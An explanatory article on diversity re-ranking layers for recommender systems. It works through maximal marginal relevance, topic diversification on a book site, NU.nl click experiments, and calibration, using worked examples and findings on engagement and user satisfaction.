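# Adding a diversity layer to an existing recommender: what it does to viewpoint exposure, engagement and user satisfaction

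## What a balancing layer does and how its cost is measured

A recommender system is a program that picks the few items a person will see from far more than anyone could look through. It chooses the posts in a social media feed, the videos listed beside the one playing, or the articles at the top of a news app. Most recommenders learn from what people did before and put first whatever they predict a person will click, watch or share. Critics have worried for years that this keeps showing people the views they already hold. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the computing research, cites reviews that found some recommenders narrowing what people see and others keeping it varied.

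A balancing layer is a second program that runs after the existing recommender (the base recommender). It reorders the recommended items, drops some or adds others so that the person sees a more varied set. The base recommender's model and training don't change.

Whether a balancing layer is worth adding depends partly on its drawbacks, which people define differently. A site's owner may worry about losing clicks, while a reader may find the new list better or worse and still click just as much. The benefit is also hard to measure, because a list can cover more subjects without including any opinion the reader disagrees with.

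### How a feed gets made

Large recommenders work in stages because running a big model over every item at every visit would be far too slow. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training industrial recommenders, describes the usual three stages. Candidate generation uses fast, rough methods to cut billions of items down to a small set that might interest the user. Ranking scores each candidate with a heavier model, which usually predicts engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Re-ranking then reorders the scored list to account for factors the score leaves out, such as variety.

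X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its feed is a useful example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Models score each post by the user's predicted engagement with it. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user. The system then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and displays them.

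The scoring has changed since then. In the code that X (2026) released in May, a model adapted from the language model Grok predicts the probabilities of fifteen user actions for each post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, lingering on it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight (negative for blocks, mutes and reports) and adds up the results. A separate step then takes the rest of the list into account by lowering the scores of posts whose author appears repeatedly. This step is a small balancing layer that the platform runs itself. It balances sources, so it would not lower the scores of twenty posts by twenty different authors who all hold the same opinion.

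### Where a layer can act

The natural place for a balancing layer on the provider's own servers is after ranking. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the base recommender supplies a list of candidates and a greedy program picks a shorter list from it, weighing relevance against variety. "Greedy" means that the program fills one slot at a time and never revises a choice. A layer this late in the pipeline can show only what the candidate list contains, and some platforms intervene earlier. *PCap* (2026) describes a system on Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods, that applies diversity caps while it is still gathering candidates, so that a more varied set of products reaches the ranking model. *PCap* also cites a team that tried diversification at every stage of a short-video platform and judged ranking the best place for it, though neither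 case concerned diversity of opinion.

An outsider can instead put the layer in the user's browser, without the platform's agreement. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which reports an experiment on X, describes the steps. The user installs a browser extension. When the page requests more posts from the platform, the extension intercepts the response before the posts appear and sends it to the researchers' server. The server scores and reorders the posts and sends them back, and the page displays them as usual. The extension can also log what the user does next.

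*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Its extension took the first 30 to 50 items that each platform served, and a server could reorder, delete or add to them. The extension has no effect on phone apps, which limits the method.

Another approach is to change the signals that the base recommender learns from, so that it produces a different list without any reordering. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, mention earlier work that modified people's watch histories to make recommendations more ideologically diverse.

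### Why people add a layer and leave the model alone

For an operator, much of the appeal is convenience. Jugovac, Jannach and Lerche (2017), in *Efficient Optimization of Multiple Recommendation Quality Factors According to Individual User Tendencies*, built a layer that takes the top of a ranked list, plus an "exchange list" of the items just below it, and swaps items between the two so that the top comes closer to the variety of the user's own past choices. Any algorithm can supply the ranked list, and the swapping is fast enough to run while the user waits. The operator can make the layer stronger or weaker by changing the length of the exchange list. A longer one gives more to choose from, but the items at its far end are the ones that the base recommender rated lowest, so reaching for them costs more accuracy. None of these adjustments requires retraining. (The tests used films and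 music, where variety meant differences in content or popularity, and accuracy fell slightly or not at all.)

A more technical reason is that variety is a property of a list, so a model that scores items one at a time cannot account for it. X, for example, designed its ranking model so that a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. This keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them, but a post gets the same score whether or not it repeats the post above it. An operator with such a model has to handle variety elsewhere or replace the model with one that scores whole lists.

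Outside researchers have fewer ways than platforms to add a balancing layer. X is unusually open, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where its running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the 2025 release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's 2026 release includes a trained ranking model that anyone can run, but the model is a miniature version. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create, offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to non-public data. But this access does not let researchers retrain a platform's model and serve the result to its users, whereas a browser extension needs only the users' consent.

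### The standard rule

The best-known rule for balancing a list, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), is older than social media. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed it for search engines and automatic summaries in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, explain the idea with a reporter who searches a newswire archive for airline disasters. The first 32 results are about TWA 800, a plane that crashed near Long Island. All are relevant, but the reporter may well give up before reaching a different crash.

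To fill the next slot in the list, the rule computes this value for each remaining item and picks the item with the highest:

λ × score − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to an item already chosen)

λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When it is 1, the second term is zero and the list keeps its original order. When it is 0, the scores have no effect and the rule picks the item least like those already in the list. When Goldstein and Carbonell ran the rule on Reuters articles about Brazil's foreign debt, lowering λ from 1 to 0.7 moved a duplicate article from ninth place to nineteenth out of twenty.

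Suppose a feed has three slots and the candidate list holds five articles about one disputed issue. A1, A2 and A3 support one side, and the base recommender scores them 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. B1 and B2 support the other side and score 0.60 and 0.50. Let similarity be 1 between articles with the same viewpoint and 0 between articles with different ones. The highest-scoring article goes in the first slot, since there are no earlier picks to compare it with. The table shows the leading article from each side at each step.

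| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First slot | A1 0.81, B1 0.54: pick A1 | A1 0.63, B1 0.42: pick A1 |
| Second slot | A2 0.665, B1 0.54: pick A2 | A2 0.295, B1 0.42: pick B1 |
| Third slot | A3 0.62, B1 0.54: pick A3 | A2 0.295, B2 0.05: pick A2 |
| Sum of original scores | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Average similarity between pairs | 1 | 0.33 |

At λ = 0.9, the penalty for repetition is 0.1, too small to close the gap between the two sides, so the reader gets three articles for side A. At λ = 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 and B1 ranks second. The last row shows intra-list similarity, a common measure of how alike the articles in a list are (lower means more varied).

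B1 takes the second slot as soon as λ falls below 0.8. Lowering λ further, even to 0.1, leaves the list at A1, B1, A2. Once each side has one article, every remaining article has a similarity of 1 to something already chosen, so all of them carry the same penalty and the original scores determine the order. In a ten-slot feed with plenty of high-scoring articles for side A, this version of the rule would give side B exactly one place. An operator who wants an even split needs another rule, such as calibration, which steers a list toward a chosen mix.

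### What the 8% is a loss of

In the example, total predicted relevance falls from 2.55 to 2.35, or about 8%. The base recommender makes these predictions, so the drop does not by itself show that users are worse off.

The base recommender picked the three articles with the highest scores, so no other three can have a higher total, whatever readers think of the more varied list. The total also counts A3 at its full 0.80, as though the reader had not just read two articles making the same case. If A3 is worth less than 0.60 to someone who has already read A1 and A2, and the score for B1 is about right, the balanced list is better. The score for B1 could also be off, because a recommender learns from how people react to what it shows them. If it has rarely shown this reader articles from side B, it has little evidence of how they react to them.

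Goldstein and Carbonell tested user preferences with only five undergraduates. The students ran searches with plain relevance ranking and with MMR at λ = 0.5, without knowing which was which. For the final task they could use either method, and four of the five chose MMR. Three of them worked out that MMR was good for getting an overview and plain ranking for exploring a single subject in depth. Five people are too few to settle anything, as Goldstein and Carbonell acknowledge, and the study tested novelty of information rather than diversity of viewpoint. Still, most of the students chose MMR even though plain ranking, by construction, had the higher predicted relevance.

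### Variety of what?

The MMR formula doesn't define "similarity", and the definition chosen determines what a layer does. In the example above, similar items were those that took the same side. Reuver, Mattis and colleagues (2021), in *Are we human, or are we users?*, define a viewpoint as a public argument or claim in a debate on some issue, such as vaccination or immigration. Viewpoint diversity is then how much the items in a list differ in their positions on the same issue. Topic diversity is how much they differ in subject, and source diversity is how much they differ in author or publisher. A list can be diverse in one of these ways and not the others. For example, if three newspapers each run an article in favour of the same immigration bill, a list of those articles has three sources but only one topic and one viewpoint.

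Most off-the-shelf similarity measures capture topic. Jugovac and colleagues, for instance, compare weighted counts of the words in item descriptions, which is sensible for films but could backfire for news. An article for abortion rights and an article against them share much of their vocabulary, so a measure based on word counts will rate them as near duplicates. A balancing layer that uses such a measure would be more likely to add a football report than the opposing argument.

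Measuring viewpoints takes more work. Reuver and colleagues break it into three steps: finding the issues in the news, finding the positions that articles take on each issue, and then computing how diverse a list is. Many researchers simply label each article or outlet as left or right. This is workable in the United States, which has two big parties, but fits less well in countries with several. Even in the US, it is hard to infer an article's position from its label when a party is split on the issue.

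Ghasemian and colleagues score a list's leaning and spread separately. Ideological alignment is whether the list favours the user's own side, and ideological diversity is how widely it spreads across the spectrum. A list made up entirely of the other side's articles would score low on both. Tone is another separate variable. A layer that moves insults down the feed may leave the balance of viewpoints unchanged, or shift it by accident if one side's posts are ruder that week.

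Diversity can be measured at two points. Exposure diversity is the variety of what a system shows a person, and consumption diversity is the variety of what the person opens, reads or watches. Wang and colleagues also stress the distinction between what a system shows and what people like or click. A layer directly controls only exposure. It can put B1 in the second slot on every visit, but if a reader scrolls past it every time, their feed will be more varied while what they read stays the same.

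Reuver and colleagues think readers will often ignore or argue against diverse recommendations if designers push everyone equally hard. People differ in how much disagreement they will tolerate, which the paper calls their "latitude of diversity". An extremist who gets a page of moderate articles may ignore them, or may argue against them and come away more convinced than before, as happened in experiments the paper cites. Reuver and colleagues would offer that reader something slightly less extreme than usual, and offer a more open-minded reader a much wider range. The paper is a research proposal and does not test this approach on readers. Still, an experiment that reports only what appeared on the screen leaves out how readers responded to it.

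### Engagement and satisfaction

If predicted relevance is a poor measure of cost, the obvious replacement is engagement, meaning what people do. Operators already record it, often as the click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times recommendations appeared). Satisfaction is what people say about the relevance, quality or value of what they saw, and it may not rise and fall with engagement.

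Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's feed, as ranked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which is roughly what a feed without a ranking algorithm would show. Participants went through both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet's politics and emotions, and about whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

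The engagement ranking chose tweets that were more partisan than those in the chronological set and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher. Over all tweets, people rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so a ranking that holds people's attention was choosing political tweets that they said they wanted less.

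These effects are modest and come from a single snapshot. The participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Survey answers are also biased, since people may report the tastes they would like to have. Even so, the finding makes engagement figures harder to interpret. A drop in clicks after someone adds a balancing layer could mean that people got a worse feed, or that they got fewer posts that they click on and then regret.

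More recent work on X points the same way and suggests a mechanism. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. They labelled each post for the basic human values it expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values that each user professed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm pushed up the feed ran slightly against them, at −0.15. (In a second round of the study the correlation stayed negative for Democrats and came out just above zero for Republicans.)

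The researchers suspect that replies explain this result. People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People reply to things that annoy them. According to documentation Twitter released in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an annoyed reply would count as strong interest. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally.

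Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what people say they want, by re-ranking each person's twenty or so tweets according to their survey answers and keeping the top ten. The new lists were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. So the more satisfying feed was probably also more one-sided, which is the opposite of what a balancing layer is meant to achieve.

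The small pool may partly explain that result. An engagement algorithm had chosen about half of the twenty tweets, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that a reader rated equally, the lists became much less hostile without tilting further toward the reader's own side. A platform with 1,700 candidates would have a better chance of finding posts from the other side that readers welcome, though the study could not test that.

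### Feelings about the other side

Several of the field experiments also test whether a different feed changes how people feel about their political opponents. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that has people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

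Milli and colleagues used a more immediate measure. After each political tweet, they asked readers whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The tweets the algorithm picked made readers feel worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, though a reaction to one tweet may fade within a day. Their paper cites a larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers surveyed people between two weeks and three months after changing their feeds and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on affective polarization.

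## Spreading topics on a book site and a Dutch news site

One of the earliest large tests of a balancing layer involved book recommendations, not politics. It grew out of a complaint that Amazon recommended only Robert Heinlein's books to one researcher and only Tolkien's to another. Each suggestion was sensible on its own, but a page of them was little help to someone who also read other things. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) built a layer that spread such lists over more topics and asked more than 2,000 readers what they thought of the result.

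Twenty years later, the Dutch news site NU.nl ran a similar test and also counted clicks. Both experiments varied topics, but neither tried to vary viewpoints or measured them. They still show what happens to clicks and satisfaction when a layer makes a list less repetitive.

### Ten books out of fifty

The readers were members of BookCrossing, a site where people pass books on to one another. After dropping rarely mentioned books and members with few ratings, the researchers had 10,339 members and 6,708 books.

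The researchers added their layer to two common kinds of recommender. A user-based recommender finds people whose past ratings resemble the reader's and suggests what those people liked. An item-based recommender suggests books that people tend to rate the same way as the ones the reader liked. The researchers suspected that the item-based kind, which Amazon used, was more likely to keep offering the same thing.

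The layer took the top 50 books from the base recommender and built a list of ten. To judge how alike two books were, it used Amazon's subject catalogue, which had 13,525 topics. It kept the top book where it was. For each later slot it ranked the remaining candidates again, this time by how little they resembled the books already on the list, and picked the book with the lowest value of:

(1 − Θ) × place in the original ranking + Θ × place in the dissimilarity ranking

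A higher Θ (theta) means more variety, the opposite of λ in maximal marginal relevance. Suppose one book is 3rd in the original ranking and 40th for dissimilarity, while another is 20th and 1st. At Θ = 0.3 their values are 14.1 and 14.3, so the first book, with the lower value, gets the slot. At Θ = 0.4 they are 17.8 and 12.4, so the second book gets it. Because the rule uses ranks and not scores, the result is the same whether the base recommender scored the 20th book slightly below the 3rd or far below it.

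The researchers first tested the layer on past data. They hid a quarter of each member's rated books and checked how many turned up among the ten recommendations. As the layer diversified more, fewer of the hidden books appeared. The drop was steepest between Θ = 0.2 and Θ = 0.4, and it was larger for the item-based recommender.

By this test, the layer only made the recommendations worse. The test is harsh because it counts a recommendation as a success only if the member had already found and rated that book, so a good suggestion the member had never heard of counts as a failure. Even without the layer, fewer than 4% of the recommended books counted as successes.

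### Worse books, better lists

The survey produced different results. Over three weeks, 2,125 members each saw one list of ten books from one of the two recommenders, with Θ set at one of six levels from 0 to 0.9. They rated their interest in each book, said whether the list covered a broad or narrow range of their reading interests, and rated the list as a whole.

Ratings of the individual books fell as Θ rose, much as the offline test had predicted. (The scale makes the size of this fall hard to interpret. A book the member had already read scored 5, above the 4 for a book that interested them "very much", so a list with fewer familiar books could score lower without being less appealing.)

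For the item-based recommender, satisfaction with the whole list peaked at Θ = 0.4, then fell below its starting point by Θ = 0.9. At the peak, the layer had replaced no more than three of the ten books on average. This small change made people like the list more, even though they liked the individual books slightly less. For the user-based recommender, the layer had no measurable effect on satisfaction.

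The evidence for the peak is fairly weak, because only about 180 people saw each version of the list and the result was significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. But a separate analysis across all the lists supports the general idea. Overall ratings depended both on how much people liked the individual books and on how broad they thought the list's range was. Together these accounted for about 30% of the variation in people's ratings.

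Ziegler and colleagues explain this with the law of diminishing returns from economics. Someone will pay less for a second glass of their favourite drink than for the first, and less again for a third. Scoring each book separately does not account for this drop in value, just as A3's score in the earlier example did not depend on the two articles above it.

### Two ways to spread the news

The book survey recorded what people said about a list but not what they then read. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) could measure behaviour directly in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* because they ran their experiment on NU.nl, a busy news site. Verachtert and Falk work for the site's publisher, DPG Media, so the company was in effect assessing its own product.

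NU.nl is free to read and has a large sports section. Its editors choose the first eight articles on the homepage. A recommender fills the next five places, another five further down the homepage, and a 20-article "For you" page in the site's apps. It considers only articles from the last 12 or 24 hours and compares their text with that of articles the reader has opened before. The editors worried that the recommender would narrow the range of topics each reader saw.

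The team's first solution was round-robin interleaving. The program groups the candidates by topic, orders each group by predicted relevance, and takes the best remaining article from each topic in turn. If the candidate list has ten sports articles at the top, then three on politics, two more on sports, and one on the economy, a six-article list would be sports, politics, economy, sports, politics, sports. The economy article moves from last place to third because it is the only one on its topic.

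NU.nl has six topics, and two of them are "Other" and "Interact with us", which holds games and questions for readers. Interleaving therefore often gave people articles on topics they had little interest in. It also didn't prevent repetition within a topic, so the second sports article could be nearly the same as the first. Three articles about one celebrity could count as varied if they appeared under General, Sports, and Media & Culture.

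The second method doesn't use topic labels. It takes the top articles from the base recommender's ranking, twice as many as the final list needs (ten for a five-article list). It then adds up each article's similarity to all the others, deletes the article with the highest total, and repeats until the list is short enough.

In a smaller example with made-up similarities, two places are open and the candidates are three football reports (F1, F2 and F3, in order of predicted relevance) and one story about the economy (E).

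| | F1 | F2 | F3 | E | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| F2 | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| F3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |

F1 has the highest total, so it is removed first. Without it, the totals are 0.7 for F2, 0.8 for F3 and 0.3 for E, so F3 is removed next. The reader gets F2 and E.

The program has deleted the article that the base recommender ranked highest, which maximal marginal relevance would never do. Pruning does not consider relevance after it has its starting set, but the size of that set limits how far down the ranking an article can come from. In a five-article list, every remaining article was in the base recommender's top ten, out of a daily pool of 150 to 300. Interleaving has no such limit and goes as far down the ranking as needed to find another topic.

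Pruning needs a numerical description of each article, and the team tried two. TF-IDF counts the words in an article and gives more weight to those that are rare in other articles. BERT is a language model that turns each article into a list of 512 numbers, and articles with similar meanings get similar lists.

### Clicks on NU.nl

For two weeks in January 2025, the site split its users at random into four equal groups. One group got the usual recommendations and each of the others got one of the balancing layers. The table gives averages over the two weeks and all three places where recommendations appeared, except for the last column, which covers only the top five articles.

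| | Click-through rate | Intra-list similarity | Most common number of topics in the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No layer | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Interleaving by topic | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Pruning with BERT | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |
| Pruning with TF-IDF | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |

On this site, adding variety raised clicks, lowered them or left them unchanged, depending on the method. Pruning with BERT made lists more varied and increased clicks by about three per thousand times recommendations were shown. Pruning with TF-IDF made lists somewhat more varied and did not change clicks. Interleaving showed people the most topics and got the fewest clicks.

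The similarity column is biased towards BERT pruning, because the team measured similarity with the same BERT descriptions the program used to decide what to delete. The number of topics, a more independent check, also rose from two to three.

Dividing the averages in the table gives interleaving a click-through rate 7.5% lower than the control group's, but Verachtert and colleagues report a difference of 5.84%. They compared the groups hour by hour because clicks vary more with the time of day than with the choice of layer, and an average of hourly differences need not match the difference between two overall averages. They also report that interleaving cut similarity by 10.88%, while the table suggests about 6%, though rounding could explain much of that gap. BERT pruning still beat all three alternatives in the hourly comparison.

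The paper reports click rates of 11% to 12%, but the site's daily traffic figures work out to about six clicks per hundred displays for the upper homepage list and just over one for the lower list. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its percentages are safer for comparing groups than for measuring how often people click.

BERT pruning recommended fewer sports articles, mainly because it cut back on football. It also recommended fewer articles from the General section, yet that section's share of clicks rose. Verachtert and colleagues think pruning moved some General articles up the list by removing sports articles above them. Interleaving and TF-IDF pruning recommended about the same proportion of sports articles, but the proportion of clicks on sports differed a lot between the two. The researchers suggest that interleaving recommended sports to everyone, while pruning mostly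 recommended sports to people who wanted it.

These are shares of all the clicks in a group. They are weak evidence of how diverse any one person's consumption was, since a section can gain clicks when its existing fans read more of it. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to tell whether people would tire of the new lists or visit more often because of them.

### Readers didn't notice the variety

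In March 2025 the team showed everyone who opened the "For you" page recommendations with BERT pruning for one week and without it the next. After readers had spent 20 seconds on the page, the team asked them in a pop-up how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the list offered a rich variety and that the articles were relevant to them.

Readers rated the pruned lists as more relevant (3.69 against 3.38) and slightly less varied (3.48 against 3.67), though the difference in variety just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

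The relevance result fits the rise in clicks, but it has several weaknesses. Only about 1.5% of the people who got the pop-up answered it, 182 in the first week and 184 in the second, and they may not be typical. The two versions ran in different weeks, so a better week for news could have produced the same difference. The "For you" page also accounted for roughly one in 800 of the site's recommendation displays around the time of the January test, so the survey and the click data mostly describe different lists. (The click results were consistent across all three places, according to the paper.)

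The variety result is more surprising, and the book survey found something similar. With the item-based recommender, readers noticed a broader range at Θ = 0.3, but their answers barely changed after that, even though measured similarity kept falling up to Θ = 0.9. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that people may be able to perceive variety only up to a point, or that they may have liked the heavily diversified lists so little that they rated them lower on everything, including variety. The second explanation doesn't fit NU.nl, where readers found the pruned lists more relevant.

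Verachtert and colleagues suspect that the program's measure of diversity didn't match what readers see as diverse. Two football reports can differ greatly in wording and meaning, but a reader may still see both as football and would notice a switch to the economy much more readily. This explanation seems plausible, but the team didn't test it in the obvious way, by surveying readers of the interleaved lists.

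The order of the list may matter too, since *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, mentions signs that it affects how people perceive a list. Intra-list similarity is the same whatever order the articles are in. Pruning keeps the remaining articles in the base recommender's order, so the less usual ones tend to be near the bottom. Someone who answered the pop-up after 20 seconds may not have reached them in a list of twenty.

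The same primer cites a study in which participants did notice different levels of variety in film recommendations. Still, a fall in intra-list similarity is poor evidence that people find a feed more varied. They also don't have to notice variety to benefit from it, since the NU.nl readers clicked more on lists they didn't find more varied.

### Why a varied list can get more clicks

A recommender rarely knows what someone wants on a particular visit. Suppose a reader comes for sport on 60% of visits and for politics on the other 40%, and the site has two slots to fill. One sport article and one politics article would give the reader something they want on every visit, compared with 60% of visits for two sport articles.

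Adding up relevance scores leads to the opposite choice. Two sport articles score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while the mixed pair scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The mixed pair therefore has 17% less predicted relevance, even though it eliminates the 40% of visits on which the reader finds nothing.

Whether variety raises clicks depends on how many articles people open. If readers open one article they want and leave, the sport pair gets 0.6 clicks per visit and the mixed pair gets 1. If they open everything on the subject they came for, the sport pair gets 1.2 and the mixed pair still gets 1. Variety helps most on sites where people pick one or two things from a list. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that BERT pruning worked this way, by making each list more likely to include at least one article the reader wanted, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

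Computer scientists worked out this argument for search engines before anyone applied it to news feeds. Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, use the query "Trojan horse", which could refer to malware or the Trojan War. Ranking results by their individual chance of being relevant gives the largest expected number of relevant results, but if they all cover the wrong meaning, none is useful. Chen and Karger instead tried to maximize the chance of at least one relevant result. Their program chooses each result as if all those above it were irrelevant, which favors other meanings of the query without an explicit goal or definition of variety. On standard test collections, it found at least one relevant document more often than ordinary ranking did.

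*On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity* (Lim, Sanner and Guo, 2012) connects this goal to maximal marginal relevance. If a user needs n relevant results and each result covers one meaning of the query, the right value of λ is roughly n/(n + 1). That gives 0.5 for a user who needs one relevant result and 0.9 for a user who needs nine, and at 0.9 variety gets very little weight.

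Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) give a more general version for recommenders in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. In their model, a user wants one type of item at a time and uses only the best few items on the list. Each extra item of the same type adds less than the last, because it matters only if it is better than the ones already there, so eventually an item of a different type adds more. For example, a user might want a romance film 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time, and watch just one. Under one common assumption about how good the films turn out to be, the best long list for this user is 70% romance and 30% action. If the user could watch every film on the list, the best list would be all romance. Peng and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and variety comes from measures that count more items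 than users can consume.

The paper uses supermarkets to illustrate a less obvious consequence of the model. More shoppers want milk than ice cream, but ice cream takes up more space because people are fussy about flavours, while almost any carton of milk will satisfy someone who wants it. A news site might likewise need more articles on a subject where readers are hard to please than on a more popular one where any decent report will do.

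### When the argument fails

The sport and politics example assumed that any sport article would satisfy a reader who wanted sport. If articles on the subject the reader wants often fail to appeal, adding a second article on the more likely subject can be worth more than adding one on the other subject. With two slots, one article on each subject is the better choice only if an article on the subject the reader wants has more than a one-in-three chance of appealing. With five slots, the best list has three sport articles and two on politics if that chance is one in two, or four sport articles and one on politics if it is one in ten.

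Variety is also worth less when the list is short and the reader strongly prefers one type. Peng and colleagues consider someone who wants comedy 90% of the time, when each film has a 40% chance of suiting a person who wants that type. By the same arithmetic as before, the best list doesn't include an action film until the sixth slot.

When a few items are far better than the rest, as with hit songs or viral videos, each extra item of the user's favourite type is another chance at something exceptional, so the returns diminish slowly. In one such case in Peng and colleagues' model, the best mix for the romance fan shifts from 70% romance to about 84%.

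The position of items also matters. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) notes that an influential earlier version of the argument assumed that everyone looks at the whole list. People differ in patience, and someone who reads only the first article gets no benefit from a different one in fifth place. This may be a drawback of pruning on NU.nl, though Verachtert and colleagues see it as an advantage that readers find their favourite subjects first and come across others only if they keep scrolling.

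Even where spreading topics helps users, a site may use a measure that hides the benefit. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) examines measures designed to reward variety. When 51% of users want one thing and 49% want another, a common measure of this kind still gives the top score to a list that ignores the 49%. Such measures average over everyone's wants, so good results for the majority can outweigh a complete failure for the rest. Takehi and colleagues propose scoring a list by how badly it serves the worst-served share of wants. In tests on existing search and film data, their re-ranking program cut the worst failures by up to 33%, in the best case with a 2% drop in average performance.

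These conditions fit what happened on NU.nl reasonably well. The homepage lists had only five slots, and interleaving usually filled each with a different topic, whether or not the reader had shown an interest in it. For someone who reads mainly sport and general news, the last two or three slots were nearly wasted. Pruning replaced near-duplicates with other articles that the base recommender already rated highly, which is much closer to the approach the theory supports.

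A varied list helps when the reader might want any of the items on it, but this gives little support for viewpoint diversity. Suppose someone wants articles from their own side of a debate on 95% of visits, and each article from the side they want has an even chance of appealing to them. The list most likely to include one they like has no opposing article until the sixth slot. To show one sooner, a site needs a reason other than getting a click.

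Pruning by word counts also wouldn't be a dependable way to find an article with an opposing view, since opposing articles on one issue can look like near-duplicates by that measure. Verachtert and colleagues didn't intend their layer to balance opinions, so after a pilot with readers, they asked about "variety" in their survey. People often take "diversity" to mean things like gender, ethnicity or political viewpoints.

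## Matching a target mix in news digests and apps

Calibration lets an editor choose the mix of articles, such as one world story for every two domestic ones, which none of the methods NU.nl tested allowed. It re-ranks a candidate list so that each category's share approaches a target. Steck proposed the method in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018) while working at Netflix. A later survey, *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), found 53 papers on calibration, most of which propose technical changes to it.

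### How calibration works

Steck's example is a viewer whose tastes, like those of Peng and colleagues' film fan, are 70% romance and 30% action. A list of ten that matched those tastes would include three action films, but a list ranked by predicted interest may well include none. In a large set of film ratings, a genre's most popular film was about 2.1 times as likely to attract a viewer as its tenth most popular. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance film ranks above the top action film.

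To measure how far a list is from its target, Steck uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of proportions. For each category, the program computes

target share × ln(target share ÷ list share)

and adds up the results. The total is zero for a perfect match. The layer then looks for the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × divergence

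A higher λ means more calibration here, whereas in maximal marginal relevance it means more weight on relevance. The program fills one slot at a time, as maximal marginal relevance does.

Suppose 80% of the articles a reader has opened were about sport and 20% about politics. A list with 90% sport and 10% politics has a divergence of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386, or about 0.044. A list split evenly between the two has a divergence of 0.3760 − 0.1833, or about 0.193. A layer that calibrates to past reading therefore penalizes the even list more than four times as heavily as the 90% sport list.

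The next table repeats the calculation for two other targets: an even split, and a blend halfway between that and the reader's past.

| List (sport/politics) | Target: past reading (80/20) | Target: blend (65/35) | Target: even split (50/50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90/10 | 0.044 | 0.227 | 0.511 |
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.223 |
| 70/30 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.087 |
| 50/50 | 0.193 | 0.046 | 0 |

The measure is also asymmetrical, as the first column shows. A list with too little sport (70/30) gets a smaller penalty than one with too much (90/10), because the divergence is most sensitive to shortfalls in small categories. This protects a reader's minor interests, as Steck intended.

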